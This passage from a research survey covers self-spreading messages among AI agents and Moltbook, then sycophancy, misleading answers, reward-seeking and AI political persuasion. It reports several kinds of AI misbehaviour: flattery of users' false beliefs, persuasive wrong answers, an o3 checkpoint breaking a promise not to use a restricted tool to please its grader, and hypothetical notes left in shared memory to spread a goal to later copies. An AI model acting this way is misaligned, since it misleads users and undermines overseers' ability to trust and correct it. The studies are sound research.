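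That selection protected the request to pass the message on, but not the claim. Suppose each meeting carries a 10% chance of losing the claim and a separate 10% chance of losing the request. Copies without the request stop spreading, so every copy still spreading after ten meetings contains it, but only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) still contain the claim. An observer who counted copies might credit the idea's success to a claim that most of them no longer contained.

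Ideologies that survived long chains mostly did so because agents copied large parts of the text exactly, which limited drift and gave selection something stable to act on. In runs of 20 meetings with the action messages, the agents sometimes altered the text on their own. When the researchers tested the versions that had survived to the end, some altered forms of two messages converted more agents than the originals. The setup was artificial, though, because the researchers erased all other files to make the changes easier to follow.

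### Where the mystical language came from

Many of the engineered messages read like the work of Lopez's personas, with their talk of echoes, consciousness and networks of awakened machines. One might conclude that mystical messages spread better and that selection had picked them out. To check, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked the model that had written the messages, Kimi K2.5, for a fresh batch and did not select among them. They also asked for a batch with reworded instructions that removed possible hints, such as references to agents losing their memory. Another model then checked each message for six themes:

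| Theme | No selection, same instructions | No selection, reworded instructions | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Formal "protocols" | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Imitation technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

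With the same instructions, no theme rose by more than nine percentage points after selection. If selection had produced the themes, they should have become much more common. Talk of a coming convergence changed the most, and it fell, perhaps because it made messages less successful. Rewording the instructions affected the themes of consciousness and persistence more than selection did. Most of the other models tested also used many of these themes, but Llama 3.3 rarely did. The mystical style therefore seems to come mainly from how models respond when asked for a self-spreading message.

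A theme can be common from the start and still help a message spread, so the researchers also tried removing the themes. In the team setting, the ideas then spread less, especially the harmful ones. Part of this decline came from the rewriting itself, because messages rewritten around two of the themes also did worse than the originals, though usually by less. In the chain setting, most rewritten ideologies spread less well, one spread better, and the action messages did about as well overall. The researchers also developed some successful new messages with few of the themes. The mystical language appears to help somewhat but is not necessary.

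These results weaken one argument about the personas of 2025. When strangers' chatbots produce the same imagery, the texts may not have a common ancestor, and the imagery may not be unusually contagious. The results also complicate the prediction that decorative features will drift, since models may keep restoring the same ones.

### What a warning can and cannot stop

A short warning stopped the action messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions saying that some ideas promote their own spread and that agents should refuse requests to do something and pass the request on. They then tried to get around the warning with Claude Haiku 4.5 by developing more than 150 new versions of the messages over 15 generations, but none spread beyond a single meeting. The warned agent often persuaded its partner to remove the message from the partner's instructions.

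Agents with no defined role were easier to convert. Those with a coding task converted fewer partners, mostly because they focused on the task and forgot to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

The warning works because these messages contain explicit requests to pass them on. An agent that follows the warning can reject a message without considering whether it is true, so the agent might also reject an accurate security notice that included a request to alert others. The warning would also do little against a false claim that agents repeated because they found it interesting.

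### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for such ideas outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit. Papadopoulos and colleagues collected posts from roughly Moltbook's first seven weeks and removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They searched these by keyword, then used a model to judge the matches, and found roughly 2,000 posts, from about 400 accounts, that seemed designed to spread themselves.

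The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning. One account or a handful had usually written most of the posts in the groups that at first looked like successful epidemics. In the most prominent case, posts invited agents to join a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts with synchronized schedules did most of the posting. Some other agents joined in, but they stopped soon after those seven did, and there was no sign that they had recruited anyone else. A joke religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer without its main promoter, but it was also popular with people, who may have kept it going.

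The search relied on keywords such as requests to repost, so it could have missed ideas that spread without such requests. The conclusion is fairly secure for explicitly self-spreading ideas, and an experiment supports it. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of Moltbook and developed messages specifically for it. Some posts converted the first agent, but that agent's own posts mixed the message with other things it had read and never converted a second agent. The only moderate success came from a program that directly overwrote an agent's instructions, so it was closer to an ordinary computer virus than to a catchy idea.

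Moltbook's agents may have had little influence on one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of about ten and compared the 30% with the best votes to the 30% with the worst. If agents learned from votes, their next posts should have moved toward the popular ones, but they moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post had no clear effect either. An agent's next 20 or so posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier posts had been. The most prominent agents also changed from day to day, so none stayed influential.

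These measurements capture the general subject and style of an agent's posts, so they could miss an agent that picked up one new belief but otherwise kept writing about the same things. The finding on votes is also disputed, because *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents did shift toward upvoted content.

Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. The typical post got its first comment within about 34 seconds, but the great majority of comments replied to the post itself rather than to another comment, so there was little back-and-forth in which one agent might find a flaw in another's argument. Research that Brach and colleagues summarize found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, which suggests that people prompted much of it.

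Ideas on Moltbook could also spread through the training data of later models. To test the effect, Brach and colleagues trained a model, Qwen2.5 14B, on the posts. With the heaviest training, its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 37% to 19%. Training on the same amount of Reddit data lowered it to 21%, so most of the drop seems to come from this kind of training on forum posts, whether agents or people wrote them.

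### Would AI systems be good hosts for ideas?

Before any of these cases, Kokotajlo (2020) asked in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* what would follow if the ideas an AI system picks up largely determine its behavior. He compared minds to ships in the age of sail. Knowing whether merchants or pirates are aboard a ship helps more in predicting where it will go than knowing the size of its hold. If ideas steer capable AI systems in the same way, these systems may have no stable goals, and their good behavior during training may reveal little about how they will behave once they meet new ideas in the world.

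Donald Hobson objected that people's susceptibility to self-spreading ideas doesn't imply that AI systems would be susceptible too. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility, and asked for reasons to think AI systems would be less susceptible than people. Daniel Filan suggested looking at the population in which ideas would spread. A single powerful system has no others to exchange ideas with, whereas many similar systems might develop ideas better suited to them than to people.

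The later evidence partly supports each of them. The agents in *Mind Viruses* could adopt new aims after a few messages, especially when they had no role or task of their own. On Moltbook, however, agents mostly behaved as they had before. Susceptibility also differed so much between models that it seems to depend on training rather than being a fixed feature of capable minds.

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that AI systems could remove a limit on how harmful an idea can be and still spread. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Almost nobody believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the community that believed it. Kulveit compares this to a disease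 that spreads poorly because it kills its hosts too quickly. That limit disappears if the disease spreads mainly in another species and only occasionally infects people. Similarly, ideas that spread mainly among AI systems could survive however much they harmed humans.

One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, world culture should have become deadly to the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to carry them. Yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another pointed out that even if an idea doesn't need human carriers, that is no reason to expect it to harm them. These are good objections to the claim that such ideas would tend to be deadly, but they don't refute Kulveit's weaker central claim that one safeguard would be gone.

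Kulveit considers mass self-destruction less likely than ideas that persuade people to put their resources into spreading those ideas through AI. But such ideas would still depend on people being able to provide money and effort, so some of the old limit would remain. The argument also applies only to ideas that spread mostly between AI systems. The personas of 2025 needed users to post their texts, and people still ran the agents on Moltbook.

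For now, people and machines are more likely to pass ideas back and forth. Kulveit's example began with an 11-year-old Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce. In May 2024, Google's AI repeated it as advice for keeping the cheese from sliding off. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Each step gave the claim a more respectable source without adding evidence for it.

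### Values that spread through memory

Some AI safety researchers worry about a slower route, through long-term memory that many copies of a model share. Suppose a model behaves well in its developer's tests, but one copy later develops an unwanted goal while working on a difficult project. Most such goals would end with the task. But if the goal involves influencing later copies, the model has a reason to leave a note in the shared memory encouraging them to adopt it. Such notes could accumulate until the goal is common, and tests before release would miss the problem because the notes would not exist yet.

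Skeptics reply that selection among notes in memory is weaker than selection in training. Training scores many attempts and adjusts the model itself. A note can only influence a model that has already been trained, and notes that bring quick benefits will probably displace those that serve a long-term plan. If intense training did not produce dangerous long-term goals, milder selection among notes is unlikely to do so. This argument is less convincing if developers worked hard to prevent such goals in training but did nothing to prevent them afterwards.

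People who share the worry reply that a model also has more reason to try to influence later copies of itself on a real project than in a training exercise. Little that it does in an exercise matters once the exercise ends, but its work on a real project remains and later copies continue it.

The *Mind Viruses* experiments support parts of both arguments. Messages survived in files after the system had erased the conversation, and a few improved without anyone redesigning them. But in most cases someone had first worked hard to create a message that would spread, and its success depended heavily on whether agents read it every time they started up. The first thing to spread through shared memory may well be more mundane than a hidden ambition. The skeptics expect bad habits that training has already produced, such as careless work and tricks for getting a high score without doing the task.

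## Models trained to win an audience's approval

Training can produce such tricks because it reinforces whatever scores well, and the score is often somebody's approval. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers put it through post-training, which shapes how it answers. In one standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt and a person picks the one they prefer. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted approval more likely. In some versions, a model rather than a person judges the answers.

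### Where truth enters and where it drops out

A typical reward model gives each answer a score and assumes that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A 60% of the time, A scores about 0.4 higher. In an idealized version of the training, each answer's probability then changes in proportion to its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

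Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model endorses it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Training at β = 5 raises endorsements to 65% if raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time, and lowers them to 3% if raters prefer the correction 60% of the time. Neither formula contains a term for truth, so truth affects the result only if raters notice it and prefer it. A slight preference in either direction can greatly change what the model tells people.

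Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that gentle training increases it if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. If a model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

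To see how often reward models have this bias, the researchers added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept only the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The correct answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, but these were mostly trivia questions whose answers a careful rater could look up.

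Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief, which requires someone to know which beliefs are false.

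### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating from the people who asked the questions. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on those ratings. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

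OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this mixture. According to the company's early assessment, several changes each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

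Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users. The user trial was a poor check on the new training signal because both measured whether people liked the answers.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI gave no figure in either statement for how much more often the update endorsed false claims, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

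### Wrong answers that convinced the judges

An earlier experiment seemed to measure such a downside. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, with access to the story, had three minutes to pick the right answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

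Because human ratings were too expensive to use throughout the training, the researchers used automatic substitutes. They trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the task. Training barely improved accuracy, but the evaluators approved of more answers and accepted many more of the wrong ones:

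| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models had often defended wrong answers with irrelevant quotations or contradicted themselves partway through. Afterwards, their invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments more consistent. Their programs also became harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

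Later work has undermined the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code never gave the reward models the stories. The model that answered the questions was given only the opening of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, since hurried human judges can't check a long source either.

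Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences version with a newer model, told it to reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full stories. Training on approval then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

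In the repaired experiment, approval rewarded true answers because both the writer and the judge had access to the truth. The original experiment is still informative about what happens when neither has access, and an argument can earn approval only by sounding right. Conceptual questions may be closer to that case.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

Advertisers and campaigners have a more direct reason to train models on approval, since they compete for it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this competition with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Both were told to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

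The audience was another model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters. One sample character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. El and Zou then trained the writers in two ways. The simpler method trained them to imitate the message most characters chose. The other, text feedback, also trained them to predict the characters' comments on both messages.

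A different model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 new messages per task for problems. In sales, it looked for misrepresentation of the product. In the other two tasks, it looked for "disinformation", which meant any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem rate before | Problem rate after | Relative change |
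|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Votes, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Votes, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Engagement, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Engagement, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

The study's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% gain means that the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests instead of the 50% expected from evenly matched writers. The 188.6% increase means that posts with added figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real deterioration, but around 95% of the trained model's posts still had no added figures.

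The abstract's other two pairings are misleading because they combine results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but in the run with that gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Even the larger rise amounts to about three more pitches with misrepresentation per thousand, which is less than the difference between repeated checks of the same untrained model's pitches.

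The measure of disinformation is also narrow. It flagged a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. It would also have flagged a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would have missed a lie without numbers. Other measures rose in most cases. For Qwen, populist language in campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9%, but such language can appear as easily in true statements as in false ones.

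El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. The rate of added figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behavior on social media fell slightly. Text feedback raised the rate of added figures in Qwen's posts by 77%, while simple imitation lowered it by 12%. After training with text feedback, about 5–6% of each model's posts contained added figures, whichever audience the model had trained on and whether it had started above or below that rate. Perhaps this audience liked a certain amount of numerical detail.

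El and Zou also showed 38 real people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. This supports using the simulation as a guide to which sales pitches people like, though the statistical test overstated the certainty because it treated each person's many choices as independent. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or posts on people.

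The simulated characters saw only the two messages, not the product description or article behind them, so they could not directly penalize made-up claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge to do so. A shopper, for example, can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. In the simulation, truth could affect a message's success only by making it more appealing, and selecting on a mixed score improves soundness least under that condition.

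### Which stage of training makes a text persuasive

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's arguments changed people's opinions, rather than which of two texts people preferred, after each of three training stages. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost much of its tendency to refuse requests. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly because it still refused to write persuasively. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. In the third stage, preference optimization, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and adjusted it toward the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

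The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these stages, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny, and gave their opinion before and after each one. On the study's agreement scale, the average change was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after the imitation stage and 0.185 after preference optimization. It was 0.055 for GPT-4 and 0.056 for the neutral texts.

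Imitation therefore made the texts about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive, and preference optimization, which trained the model to favor winners over losers, added almost nothing. One likely reason is that both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model had little left to learn from the second. The finding is also less certain than the averages suggest because the effects depended on people's initial opinions. In a supplementary analysis that accounted for this, GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than the neutral ones, and preference optimization produced less persuasive texts than imitation alone.

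The study did not check whether the texts were accurate, so it doesn't show whether they became less true as they became more persuasive. The next section covers larger experiments that trained models to change political opinions and did check accuracy.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on approval might learn to give good answers, or to work out what its grader wants and give that. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards good answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

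They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward a certain way of writing code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the alternative. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of using the style when the grader likes it − rate of using it when the grader dislikes it

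The gap would be large and positive for a model that followed the grader, and negative for one that followed the rival authority. Telling the model what the grader wants would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified whom each model had learned to please.

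They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. These versions had received no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the models' preferences between users, leadership and an invented European law changed little. The size of the trend varied between tests.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other implied the reverse:

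| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, even though the documents that said so also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

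The training run was meant to improve capabilities and did not reward winning over an audience, so these results are only indirect evidence about training for approval. They do suggest a limit to what better graders can achieve. A grader who reliably detects false claims could make such a model honest wherever it predicts it would be caught. But on a conceptual question, the same model would have reason to give whichever argument it predicts the grader will find convincing.

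## Political persuasion and the accuracy of its facts

Researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have built chatbots that do this openly. Before each reply, a second model predicts which of a dozen drafts will most change the reader's mind, and the reader sees only that draft. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with using larger models, different instructions and personal information about the reader. It also checks the facts the chatbots used. With 76,977 British participants, 707 political positions and more than 91,000 conversations, it is probably the largest study of its kind.

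### How the study measured opinions and facts

Each participant rated a position, such as a policy on housing or immigration, on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position. The chat lasted two to ten turns, about nine minutes on average, and afterwards the participant rated the position again on the same scales. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means the average final rating was 10 points higher than the control group's, which is different from one person in ten changing sides.

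A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. When the researchers contacted some of the GPT-4o participants a month later, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues give the number of models as 19 in the abstract, but as 17 in the preprint's discussion and the analysis of model size. The list of models adds up to 19 if Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size count separately, and 17 if they count as one. In the version accepted by *Science*, they use 19 in the discussion.

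The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the chatbots' messages. Another version of GPT-4o then searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score above 50 as accurate. For a sample of 198 messages, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. However, the researchers had chosen the sample to cover the whole range of accuracy, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with typical messages.

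By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. The figure covers only the individual claims, not whether they supported the conclusion.

### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive when their training was otherwise the same. Among open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way, ten times more training computation raised persuasion by about 1.8 points. The larger models in this group also made more accurate claims.

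Among the AI companies' own models, size had no clear effect, and the companies' post-training seemed to matter more. The March 27, 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The March version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion post-training, which is post-training designed specifically to make a model more persuasive. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they left the chatbot itself unchanged and used a reward model to choose its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last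 experiment, and the participant received the one with the highest prediction.

A little statistics shows when this kind of selection should work. The best of 12 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If the predictions were roughly normal, the gain from choosing one reply would be

expected gain = 1.63 × r × σ

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual persuasiveness, and σ is how widely the candidates differ in actual persuasiveness. Increasing the number of candidates to 20 only raises 1.63 to 1.87. If the candidates are nearly identical, σ is small and even a perfect predictor gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is why the reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3 but only 0.6 points to the companies' models, which started at 9.8. With its help, the small Llama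 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Imitation added almost nothing. Dalmiere and colleagues found the opposite, with a large gain from imitation and none from preference optimization. Their model initially refused to write persuasively, so it probably had more to learn from examples.

The researchers also assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The most successful instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out a person's views at length before arguing) both did worse than the bare instruction.

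Personalization had a small effect. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and some also received details such as age, education and party. Together these methods added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

Most of the methods that increased persuasion made the claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
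|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation, open models | +1.8 | Higher |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |

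Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and imitation made claims more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the loss of accuracy was not inevitable. The accuracy figures are also not very stable. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to use facts, 56% of its claims were accurate in one experiment and 72% in the next.

### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

An instruction to use facts may have produced falsehoods because of what Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the companies' models.

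When the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the number of claims it made per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 and 2 under the other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate, compared with 16% of 5.6 claims, or about one, in the average conversation.

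These figures fit two explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent whatever evidence suits its case. Or false claims might be a by-product of the number of facts, because a model supplying 25 in nine minutes runs short of ones it can state accurately.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy affects persuasion by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. That is one extra false claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each.

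In a statistical comparison of all the experimental conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The number of inaccurate claims was not itself assigned at random, so the comparison can't rule out hidden differences between conditions, but it also favors the by-product explanation.

If that explanation is right, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, and at most slightly less. A developer who selects for persuasion will then get more claims, but that selection won't keep the extra ones from being false. Experiments on conspiracy theories test the effect of truth more directly, by having the same model argue for both true and false conclusions.

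People do better than this when they are asked to judge whether each claim is true, as in Vellani and colleagues' experiment. During a political conversation, they may not stop to do that, especially when the next message contains several more figures.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims drives persuasion, AI should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the models had instructions to supply information when arguing about politics.

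The researchers gave their human persuaders considerable help. They found the best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions they thought they could argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

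| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured against a chat about a nonpolitical topic, and the lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone. For that experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

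The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers slowed and shortened its replies. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write less. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted the target each day until the AI's average length was close to the debaters'.

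The limits also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them. This supports the idea that volume gave the AI its advantage, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

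The study also strengthens the case that accuracy made little difference. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, counting those alone should have predicted persuasiveness better. Thirteen groups are too few to make much of the gap, but within the conversations themselves, accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with changes of opinion. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

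In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' company had spent seven years raising money for. Compared with a chat about something else, a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures. The 14.7 pence difference is well established, but the ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

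The effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked participants for their political opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

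### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas most people who receive a political message can ignore it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures how attitudes change when people are made to see a message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A method can fail because few people receive the message, even if it is excellent at persuading those who do.

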